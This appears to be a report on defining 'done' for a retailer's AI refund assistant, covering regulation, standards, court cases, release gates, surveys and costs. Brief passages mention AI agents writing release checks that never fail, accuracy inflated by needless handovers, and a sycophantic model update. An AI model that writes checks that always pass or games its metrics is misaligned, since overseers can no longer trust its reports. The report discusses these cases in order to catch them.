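Private companies can use the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. Its four functions are govern (assign responsibility), map (describe the use and its risks), measure, and manage. It recommends that organisations document the limits of a system's knowledge, monitor the system after release, and assign someone to switch it off if it doesn't behave as intended. NIST added a profile for generative AI in July 2024. A year later, the White House's AI Action Plan called for a revision to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. These changes concern which harms to consider and don't affect the advice on monitoring or shutdown.

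### Approving changes in advance

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve future changes to a model in medical device software before the manufacturer makes them. Manufacturers usually need a new FDA review if a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, which is slow for software they want to retrain regularly. In December 2022, Congress therefore allowed the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device. The FDA's guidance of December 2024, reissued in August 2025, divides the plan into three parts.

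Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans, and it expects to retrain the software for a new brand of scanner.

1. **The planned changes.** The company describes exactly what it intends to change, here the model's training on images from the new scanner. The software's purpose stays the same.
2. **The protocol.** It specifies where the new images will come from, how it will retrain and test the model, and how it will release the update. It also sets the pass mark, for example detecting at least 92% of strokes in 500 scans that the model has not seen, with no loss of accuracy on older scanners.
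3. **The impact assessment.** It compares the benefits and risks of each change and considers how several changes might interact.

After approval, the company can release an update without a new submission if the update stays within the plan and passes the tests. If the retrained model detects only 89% of strokes, the company cannot release it under the plan. If the company wants the software to look for tumours as well, it has to make a new submission to the FDA, because that would be a new purpose.

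The AI Act has a similar mechanism, and the instructions for use must list changes that the provider determined in advance. The retailer can copy the idea without a regulator. The product manager could approve in advance all prompt edits that pass the whole eval set and don't change the payment rules, but require a separate sign-off for a new model or a higher payment limit. Developers would get faster decisions on routine changes.

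### What a certificate shows

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. It requires the organisation to assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit its own work and correct problems. An annex lists 38 controls, including monitoring systems in operation and giving users information. The organisation must state which controls it uses and explain why it leaves out any others.

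To certify a company, outside auditors interview staff and check a sample of records. A certificate shows that the company's management system meets the standard and that the auditors found adequate evidence that the company follows it. It doesn't show that the refund assistant answers 95% of questions correctly. The company sets many of its own targets, so it could set this one at 80%, measure its results carefully and still pass. A certificate may cover only one product or department, so buyers should check its scope. The standard is separate from the EU's harmonised standard on quality management, so a certificate doesn't create a presumption that a system complies with the AI Act.

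Other standards deal more directly with daily engineering work. ISO/IEC 25059 (2023) defines quality characteristics for AI systems, such as robustness and users' ability to control them, which a team can use as headings for its acceptance criteria. ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 (2020) gives guidance on testing systems whose correct output is hard to specify. Its methods include metamorphic testing, in which testers change an input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output. If a customer asks about a blue kettle instead of a red one, the return deadline should stay the same. If the delivery date moves from 20 days ago to 40, the assistant's answer about whether the customer can return the kettle should change from yes to no. This lets testers find inconsistent answers without writing an approved answer for every question, although an assistant that consistently quotes the wrong deadline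 could pass the first test.

### Who answers for a wrong statement

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is the best-known ruling on a chatbot's wrong advice. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. But the airline did not grant these reductions after travel, and it refused him the refund. Moffatt took the case to the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims.

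Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. In February 2024, the tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. It awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

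The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct rule, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. A source link therefore helps attentive customers but may not protect the retailer if the answer contradicts the source. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and a small-claims decision is weak evidence of what a higher court would decide. But the tribunal's reasoning depends on ordinary principles about careless statements, which exist in many legal systems.

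Later rulings on false statements by AI have been mixed, and they concern defamation, not customer service. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled in May 2025 that OpenAI was not liable after ChatGPT told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. ChatGPT had displayed warnings about errors, and the journalist quickly found that the claim was false. In September 2025, a Hamburg court issued a preliminary order against xAI over a false statement by its chatbot Grok about the funding of Campact, a German campaign group.

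The warnings helped OpenAI, but a disclaimer may not protect a retailer in the same way. The journalist did not believe the claim and could check it against a court document. A customer who asks a retailer about its returns policy has much more reason to trust the answer and less reason to check it elsewhere.

### Which duties bind the refund assistant

The refund assistant does not appear to be high-risk under the AI Act. The table compares the EU requirements for it with those for a high-risk system.

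| Criterion | High-risk system | Refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Written limitations | Technical documentation and instructions for use | Voluntary |
| Pass mark for accuracy | Thresholds that the provider sets before testing | Voluntary |
| Monitoring | A written plan and data collection throughout the system's life | Voluntary |
| Rollback | Power to correct, disable or withdraw the system; no explicit rehearsal duty | Voluntary |
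| Human oversight | People who can override and stop the system | Voluntary |
| Uncertainty of each answer | Help with interpreting output, where applicable | Voluntary |
| Notice that it is AI | Compulsory if it interacts with people | Compulsory |
| Marking of generated text | Compulsory if it generates text | Probably compulsory |

The retailer must also take measures to support its employees' knowledge of AI. Before the Omnibus softened this duty, companies had to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge. Data protection law applies to the stored conversations. It may also give customers a right to human intervention if the assistant alone makes a decision with a legal or similarly serious effect on them. Closing a customer's account for suspected fraud might have such an effect, but a late reply about a kettle is very unlikely to.

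Adding a function can change the software's legal category. If the retailer lets the assistant judge whether a customer is creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, that function would probably be high-risk. Using AI to evaluate support staff from the overrides the retailer records could also be high-risk. The team should therefore check the legal category again, as well as repeat its technical tests, whenever it adds a function.

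### Better engineering or more paperwork?

Critics doubt that the AI Act's burden is worthwhile. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. She calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly allow more time. In the preamble to the Omnibus, the EU accepts part of the criticism, acknowledging that strict duties on AI knowledge created an extra burden, particularly for smaller companies. But it attributes the wider burden to late standards and unprepared authorities. This is a reason to make the duties more specific, but not necessarily to drop them.

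Companies may also do very little in response to a vague duty. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit. Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Employers have considerable discretion to decide whether the law covers their tool, so outsiders can't tell how many of the others broke it.

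One argument for legal duties is that many developers voluntarily disclose little about limitations and safety tests. A law can make such disclosures more common, but it is harder to show that it also makes the systems better. The AI Act's high-risk rules can't provide evidence of this because providers don't have to follow them yet.

Duties are most likely to improve engineering when a company has to run a test to meet them. The makers of the stroke software must choose a pass mark before they retrain it, and they can't release a version that falls short. The duty to make overseers aware of automation bias is much easier to meet through paperwork alone. A provider could go further by planting errors and reporting how many the overseers catch, but the article on human oversight doesn't require that figure.

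## How do teams put the criteria to work, and what do they cost?

European law leaves most of the refund assistant's criteria to the retailer, so the team has to decide which changes each criterion applies to, who checks it, and what happens when a version does not meet it.

### Where each criterion belongs

The definition of done suits conditions that any small change could break. For the retailer, these include the $50 limit, a complete trace for every answer and an up-to-date failure register. The 95% pass mark belongs in the refund assistant's acceptance criteria, because a tool that suggests gifts would need a different mark. Tests that take too long to repeat after every change, such as the trial with 400 customers, belong in the release gate.

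The choice also affects who can relax a condition. Jocham, Coleman and Sutherland (2025), in *Scrum Guide Expansion Pack*, say a team may change an item's acceptance criteria during a Sprint but must not weaken the definition of done. If the limit on false promises were only an acceptance criterion, a team short of time could relax it late in the Sprint. The retailer should put that limit in the definition of done and leave the length and tone of answers to the acceptance criteria.

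Leaving too much for the gate can hide unfinished work. In *How many Definitions of Done does Scrum need?* (2025), a Scrum.org forum discussion, one participant describes a team that used several definitions of done because legal and security approval took longer than a Sprint. The team called work done before it had either approval, and problems surfaced late, when they cost more to fix. Another participant asks clients how much time and work it takes to get from their definition of done to working software in production. The retailer could track this too.

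Many changes don't affect the AI, and a developer who corrects a typo in the page footer shouldn't have to run an eval. In *definition of success*, Ahava recommends putting analytics in the definition so that developers always ask whether they should measure a feature. He accepts "no" as an answer. The retailer's definition could similarly include the question "Does this change affect what the model receives, what it may do, or what customers see?" If the answer is no, the AI conditions don't apply.

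### Matching the list to the risk

A retailer whose assistant starts by writing drafts for employees needs fewer conditions than one whose assistant issues refunds. The table shows how the list of conditions might grow, using only illustrative values.

| | Drafts for employees | Answers to customers | Answers and payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 100 questions | 300 questions, and 3,000 for false promises | The same, plus attempts to obtain refunds by fraud |
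| Monitoring | Employees report bad drafts | Employees grade a daily sample | Software also checks every payment |
| Withdrawal | Within a day | Within 30 minutes | Payments stop within a minute |
| Human oversight | An employee sends every reply | Employees review doubtful answers | An employee also approves refunds above $50 |

Many teams start with the first column. In interviews with 20 teams that run AI agents, reported in *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), practitioners said they released agents internally first because mistakes matter less there and more people can watch. But an employee who sends drafts without reading them gives customers little protection, so even teams using the first column need to check that employees review the drafts.

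### The refund assistant's definition of done

This table lists the retailer's conditions. The last column shows which are, strictly speaking, acceptance criteria or gate tests, but a version should meet every condition in the table before customers get it.

| Condition | Evidence | Threshold | Owner | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant can't pay more than $50 per order | Functional tests that bypass the model | All pass | Lead developer | Definition |
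| The team has dealt with known failures | Failure register | No open entry that blocks release | Product manager | Definition |
| Every answer leaves a trace | Count of answers and complete traces | At least 99% complete | Operations engineer | Definition |
| Customers know they are dealing with AI | A tester opens the chat | Notice appears before the first answer | Legal counsel | Definition |
| False promises are rare | 3,000 random questions | None found | Head of finance | Definition, with the full test at the gate |
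| Answers are right | At least 300 random questions | 95% right, with the interval above 90% | Product manager | Acceptance criteria |
| The assistant hands over doubtful questions | 1,000 graded answers, and 100 questions the documents don't answer | It hands over at least half of the wrong answers, and needless handovers are at most 8% of all answers; it declines or hands over 95 of the 100 | Data scientist | Acceptance criteria |
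| Customers can recognise doubtful answers | Trial with 400 customers | They accept at least 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers and reject at most 5 points more right ones | Designer | Gate |
| Staff can detect and undo faults | Planted faults and a rollback rehearsal | Alarm within 15 minutes, or one working day if it depends on grading; old version back within 30 minutes | Operations engineer | Gate |
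| Reviewers catch errors | 200 planted errors and 200 right answers | At least 140 errors caught, including 25 of each type; at most 10 right answers changed | Head of support | Gate |
| A supervisor can stop payments | Unannounced drill | Within one minute | Head of support | Gate |

The 8% limit on needless handovers replaces the 5% limit in the failure register. The 70% confidence rule leads to more needless handovers than the 5% limit allows. The product manager would have to justify the change in the register.

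### Owners, automatic checks and exceptions

Each line has one owner, who decides what happens if the assistant misses the threshold but doesn't have to do all the work. The head of finance owns the limit on false promises because finance pays for them. *How Do You Define a Product-Level Definition of Done Across Teams?* (2025), a post on Scrum.org, similarly argues that the people who bear the consequences of failure should help write the definition. It recommends a common core for all teams, to which each team adds its own conditions. A company with several AI features could use the table's headings as a template and leave the thresholds blank, so that each team has to choose its own.

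When no owner is named, teams may assume that someone else is monitoring. Breck, Cai and colleagues found in *The ML Test Score* (2017) that several Google teams relied on a larger service to detect faults in the data it sent them. That service might not check for what the smaller teams needed. The retailer's developers could make the same mistake by assuming that whoever edits the returns policy also removes the old page from the search index.

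Software can check some criteria whenever a developer submits a change. It can run the payment tests, count traces and have a model judge grade the eval set, then block the change if a result is too low. Teams also need to test that the block works. Tran, Patel and colleagues' *MLOps-Bench* (2026), a set of exercises for AI coding agents, includes a release check that never fails among its examples of plausible but faulty work. To rule this out, the retailer could raise the payment limit to $500 in a test copy and confirm that the software rejects the change.

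Eventually someone will want to release a version that misses a threshold. Suppose the fix for outdated return deadlines isn't ready, and the assistant makes 40 false promises a day instead of the permitted 10. A two-week exception would mean 420 extra false promises (30 × 14), which could cost $21,000 at $50 each. The head of finance can then weigh this estimate against the cost of waiting.

The person who grants an exception should not be the person responsible for meeting the deadline. The written exception should name the missed condition, the temporary safeguard and an end date. Software should switch off the affected part on that date unless someone renews the exception. The retailer might allow one renewal, and no exceptions for the payment limit or the legally required AI notice.

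Scrum itself has no such exceptions, but a team can often release a more limited product instead. For example, if employees answered all questions about recently changed rules, the assistant could answer the rest and meet the limit on false promises without an exception.

### Schemes that companies and researchers have published

Google's ML Test Score is an early published checklist for machine learning in live products. It has 28 tests, seven each on data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team gets half a point for a test it runs by hand and documents, and a full point for one that runs automatically and repeatedly. The final score is the lowest of the four section totals.

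Suppose a team scores 5 for data, 4 for model development, 6 for infrastructure and 1.5 for monitoring. Its overall score is 1.5, the lowest of the four, which the scale describes as a first pass that may need more investment. The average, about 4.1, would have counted as strong. Adding data tests would not raise the overall score, but automating the three monitoring tests the team now runs by hand would raise it to 3, or "reasonably tested". Breck and colleagues acknowledge that this method can hide one person's good work, and in 2017 they didn't yet know how that would affect adoption.

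Interviewers used the list with 36 Google teams. One team discovered that a thousand-line file that prepared its model's data was completely untested. Another realised it couldn't tell whether its worldwide service was giving poor predictions in a single country. No more than 80% of the teams used any given test on the list.

Convenience seemed to strongly influence which tests teams adopted. Teams that tried new models on a small share of traffic usually did so because their release software made it easy. One team without such software tried it once and found the process so painful that they vowed never to repeat it. A retailer might therefore benefit more from a button that restores the previous version than from another written rule about rollbacks.

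Some of the 28 tests apply only to companies that train their own models, but others suit the refund assistant. One checks whether a simpler model would work as well. The retailer could compare the assistant with an ordinary search box that displays the relevant policy passage. Google had a programme, ML Test Certified, to help engineers apply the list. OpenAI and Anthropic described parts of their release processes in their reports on the faults of 2025 and 2026, and mostly promised broader evals and more gradual releases.

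**RefineML** is an approach to planning machine learning projects. *Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Romao, Araújo and colleagues, 2026) describes its use in a project between PUC-Rio, a Brazilian university, and the security company EXA. From June to November 2025, a team of ten built models that detect scam messages and unsafe websites. The team kept one backlog for ordinary software and another for machine learning, in which each item concerned either data or a model.

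The method divides a model's progress into "Layers of Done", each with its own metrics and acceptance criteria. The first layer is an imitation of the model that returns output in the right format, so that software developers can build the screens while the model is still in development. A later layer is a model good enough to test with real users. The team could then tell managers that it had finished layer 1 and was working on layer 2, instead of giving them a vague percentage.

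The scam-message model went into use within the first two Sprints and outperformed EXA's existing solution. But the evaluation of RefineML itself consists of the opinions of 12 people involved in the project, which the lead researcher had helped run, and there was no comparison team. Two junior developers found the method hard to learn and apply. Some team members thought the initial specification, which draws on a catalogue of 60 concerns, was too long, and the team didn't always consult it later. Nobody had found a way to estimate how long it would take to raise a model's accuracy by, say, 5%.

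The layers could also bring back the nearly finished work that Scrum tries to prevent. One participant in the Scrum.org discussion remembers a team that never presented working features and kept changing the meanings of its stages "Done", "Done Done" and "Done Done Done". The retailer can reduce this risk by giving each layer a fixed test and calling it done only when somebody can use the result. Drafts that employees use would meet that standard, unlike a mock-up that always returns the same sentence.

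MLOps-Bench shows what each stage of delivery could hand to the next. A team at Oracle built its 212 tasks from 31 public software projects. In one task, the agent has to build a release process for a system that predicts hospital waiting times. The first two columns below summarise the task's required outputs, and the third gives possible equivalents for the refund assistant.

| Stage | Required output | For the refund assistant |
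|---|---|---|
| Data | A checked, numbered version of the data | A list of current policy pages |
| Features (the model's inputs) | A version number and normal values | The prompt version and the format of order records |
| Training | A model version and its test results | The supplier's model version and the eval results |
| Serving | A deployment file and readiness checks | A release number and a successful test conversation |
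| Monitoring | Thresholds for drift, delays and errors | The tripwires and the fields in each trace |
| Governance | The evidence, a decision and a version to return to | The completed definition of done and the previous release |

The final decision must be "blocked", "canary_only" or "approved". "Canary_only" allows release to only a small share of users, which would suit a version with inconclusive test results.

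The tasks are exercises generated with the help of AI, so they don't show how companies actually work, but the results show how partial success can mislead. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with the older model GPT-5.5, passed 68.7% of the individual tests but completed only 31.2% of the tasks. A newer model may do better, but a team that has an agent write its release checks should still test every condition, because a process that meets most of its requirements can still approve a bad version.

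### How many teams do this

The most detailed figures come from LangChain, which sells tools for testing and monitoring agents. Its *State of Agent Engineering* describes a public survey from November and December 2025 with 1,340 responses, 63% of them from the technology industry.

| Practice | All respondents | With agents in production |
|---|---|---|
| Some form of observability | 89% | 94% |
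| Detailed traces of individual steps | 62% | 71.5% |
| Evals on a test set | 52.4% | Not given |
| Evals of live answers | 37.3% | 44.8% |
| No evals | 29.5% | 22.8% |

If the same people answered both questions, more than a third had observability but no evals on a test set. They could investigate a wrong answer after a complaint but might not know how often the agent was wrong.

People still do much of the evaluation. Besides the interviews, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed 306 practitioners in 2025. Among the 86 whose agents were in production or a pilot, 74% of deployed agents relied mainly on human evaluation. They also report that 75% of teams used no formal benchmark, partly because suitable ones were scarce and hard to create. A 2026 survey by Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, estimated that people verify 69% of agents' decisions. That figure doesn't show how carefully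 people check, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they reviewed.

*The 2026 State of AI Engineering* (Yaron, 2026) presents a survey with 1,048 responses, which the investment firm Amplify ran with the software companies Notion and Vercel. The most common form of evaluation was informal "vibe review", in which people try the system and judge it by impression. Among respondents who build agents, the share whose agents can change data rose from 52% to 89% in a year. The leading controls were human approval and limits on what an agent may do.

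Interviews help explain why informal checks persist. In *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), 12 practitioners described these "vibe checks" as an essential first step before formal measurement. Thirteen had tried automated tests, such as word-overlap scores and public leaderboards, and often considered them close to useless. Their criticism has some basis, since such scores handle return deadlines badly. But the results of informal checks depend on who does the checking, and Google's team with the worldwide service had also relied on its own use of the product. Eleven practitioners described turning their informal checks into reusable ones.

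The respondents in all these surveys chose to take part, and most of them build AI products, so the shares are probably too high for companies in general. Neither LangChain's report nor Yaron's talk gives a figure for rehearsed rollbacks or planted errors, two of the more demanding lines in the retailer's table.

### Should "done" include results for customers?

Gothelf, in *How to write a definition of done for an AI feature* (September 2026), argues that evals describe how the system behaves but not whether it helps anyone. He would attach four things to a feature's evals before calling the feature done. The retailer's version might look like this.

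| Attachment | For the refund assistant |
|---|---|
| Required score | 95% of answers right |
| Outcome for users | Fewer customers ask about the same refund again within seven days |
| Person who deals with failures | The product manager for customer support |
| Date for refreshing the eval set | The first Monday of each quarter, with recent customer questions |

His example is the American grocery chain Albertsons, which told the Wall Street Journal that customers who used its AI shopping assistant spent 10% more, and up to 26% more with the fuller version. An eval can check whether the assistant suggests products that are in stock, but not whether a customer remembered to buy milk. He admits that higher spending doesn't prove this either, because the customer may already have milk at home. People planning a large shop may also be more likely to use the assistant, and they would have spent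 more anyway.

Watson (2026), in *AI Broke Your Definition of Done*, goes further and wants the last line of the definition to require confirmation that customers got the intended result. Without that confirmation, he writes, "the work isn't done; it's shipped". He argues that AI now produces code with so little effort that finished code is weak evidence of progress. He also cites a study by the software company Pendo that found people rarely or never use 80% of features. But use is a poor measure of value for some features, such as the retailer's switch for stopping payments, which staff will hardly ever use if all goes well.

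Critics object that results for customers can't be measured until after release. Mountain Goat Software's *Is the Distinction Between Outcomes and Output Overdone?* gives the example of a team that wants to halve the defects users find in the first 30 days after release. The team can't know whether it has succeeded until those 30 days are over, so it needs something it can measure sooner, such as the number of automated tests. If the definition of done included the result for customers, Scrum's rules would stop the team from releasing the feature until customers had benefited from it, which can't happen before release.

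Jocham and colleagues avoid this by using two definitions. "Output Done" sets the quality that work must reach before release. "Outcome Done" specifies the evidence of benefit that the team will look for after release, preferably chosen in advance so nobody can reinterpret the results. The critical review *The Scrum Guide Expansion Pack* (2025) welcomes the distinction because too many organisations count features instead of solved problems, but warns that two kinds of "done" may confuse teams that still struggle with one. In the Scrum.org discussion, one participant would drop the word "done" for outcomes, because people expect work to meet every item in a definition of done, whereas an outcome measure evaluates an experiment.

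AKF Partners' *The Best Definition of Done for Agile* proposes a compromise in which the team releases the work but counts it as done only a week later, if it has met its availability and cost targets and made progress towards its business goal. The consultancy suggests tracking release speed separately from the speed of creating value.

A week would be too short for the refund assistant. Suppose 12% of customers currently ask about the same refund again within seven days, and the retailer hopes to reduce this to 10%. The retailer needs about 3,800 customers on each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each answer goes to a different customer and the new version gets 10% of the traffic, reaching that number takes four days, and seeing who asks again takes another seven. Wrong return deadlines may take weeks longer to discover.

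The critics are right that a team can't measure a feature's results before releasing it, but the completion criteria can still include those results. The retailer can release a version that meets its definition and set a date, perhaps six weeks later, when the product manager must keep, change or remove it. The retailer should also review graded answers then, because customers who stop asking again may have given up.

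### What the criteria cost

For the refund assistant, most of the work comes after release. Suppose grading or reviewing an answer takes three minutes. Before the first release, employees grade the answers to 3,000 random questions and to 100 questions that the documents don't answer. This takes 155 hours, or about 22 seven-hour shifts. The 3,000 graded answers can also be used for the accuracy and confidence tests. After release, grading 400 answers a day takes 20 hours and reviewing 1,000 doubtful ones takes 50, so the retailer needs ten people a day.

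At the earlier estimates of $5 per handover and $50 per wrong answer, the reviews cost $5,000 a day and prevent up to $10,500 in losses if reviewers catch 210 errors. The daily grading prevents losses only if the team acts on the results, so its value depends on how often the assistant gets worse and how soon the team responds.

The criteria also slow down small changes. If employees had to grade 300 answers after every prompt edit, each edit would take 15 hours of work. A model judge can do most of the grading, and employees can check only the answers whose verdict changed between versions. Checking 22 changed verdicts takes about an hour, but this method misses errors that the judge fails to detect in both versions.

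Longer lists also delay good versions by chance. If a sound version has a 95% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it passes all ten only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). With 20 tests, that falls to 36%. Definitions tend to grow, as respondents to the 2020 survey often reported. A team can look for items to drop by checking which past releases each item would have stopped, as Maiorano did with the measures in his release gate.

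Teams are likely to **tick boxes** when producing a document is enough to meet a condition. The review of the Expansion Pack predicts that regulated companies will turn the definition into a demand for paperwork and formal approvals. The retailer's failure register could also become mere paperwork if the team copied old entries and changed the date. It is harder to record a false result by accident when the entry names the test and gives the release number, and a colleague can repeat the test.

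Gaming is a particular problem when people's performance reviews depend on a number. *A Better Path to the Definition of Done* (jbrains) describes teams that inflate their estimates and demand credit for unfinished work when they are under pressure to look faster. Mountain Goat Software considers deliberate gaming rare if a later result will reveal it within a few months, but bases this on experience, not data.

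A team can easily game a target for an AI feature, perhaps without realising it. Suppose an assistant gets 80 of 1,000 questions wrong, which is too many. If it hands over 120 questions, 36 of which it would have got wrong, only 44 of its remaining 880 answers are wrong. Its accuracy rises from 92% to 95%, although no answer has improved. The retailer's limit on needless handovers would catch this, because the other 84 handovers were needless and make up 8.4% of all questions.

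A team can also repeat a test until the software passes. The assistant that is right 92% of the time has an 18% chance of scoring 95 or more on one set of 100 questions, but about a 63% chance of doing so at least once in five fresh sets. The team should therefore decide before the first run how many will count, and record every run.

### Do longer lists reduce failures?

None of the schemes above provides evidence that completion criteria reduce failures. Breck and colleagues found missing tests at Google and reported that scores mostly matched other impressions of the systems, but they didn't report whether teams with higher scores had fewer faults. The evaluation of RefineML and the 2020 survey measured opinions. Even a comparison of failure rates could mislead, because careful teams may write longer lists of criteria and would have had fewer failures anyway.

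The post on common definitions suggests that a definition that feels easy is probably too weak, but a definition can also be difficult without being useful, as a 40-page form could be. There is better evidence for individual checks. Maiorano's gate rejected versions whose safety rules he had removed, and a sycophancy eval might have stopped OpenAI's April 2025 update. A team can add such checks one at a time and see which problems each one catches.

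The retailer could record how many hours each completion criterion takes, which releases it holds up and whether each delay was justified. After a year, the record might show that the trace check stopped six faulty versions in ten hours of work, while the customer trial took 120 hours and stopped none. The retailer could then repeat the trial only when the uncertainty display changes. It should not judge the payment drill by these measures, because the drill prepares staff for a fault that may occur only once in several years.
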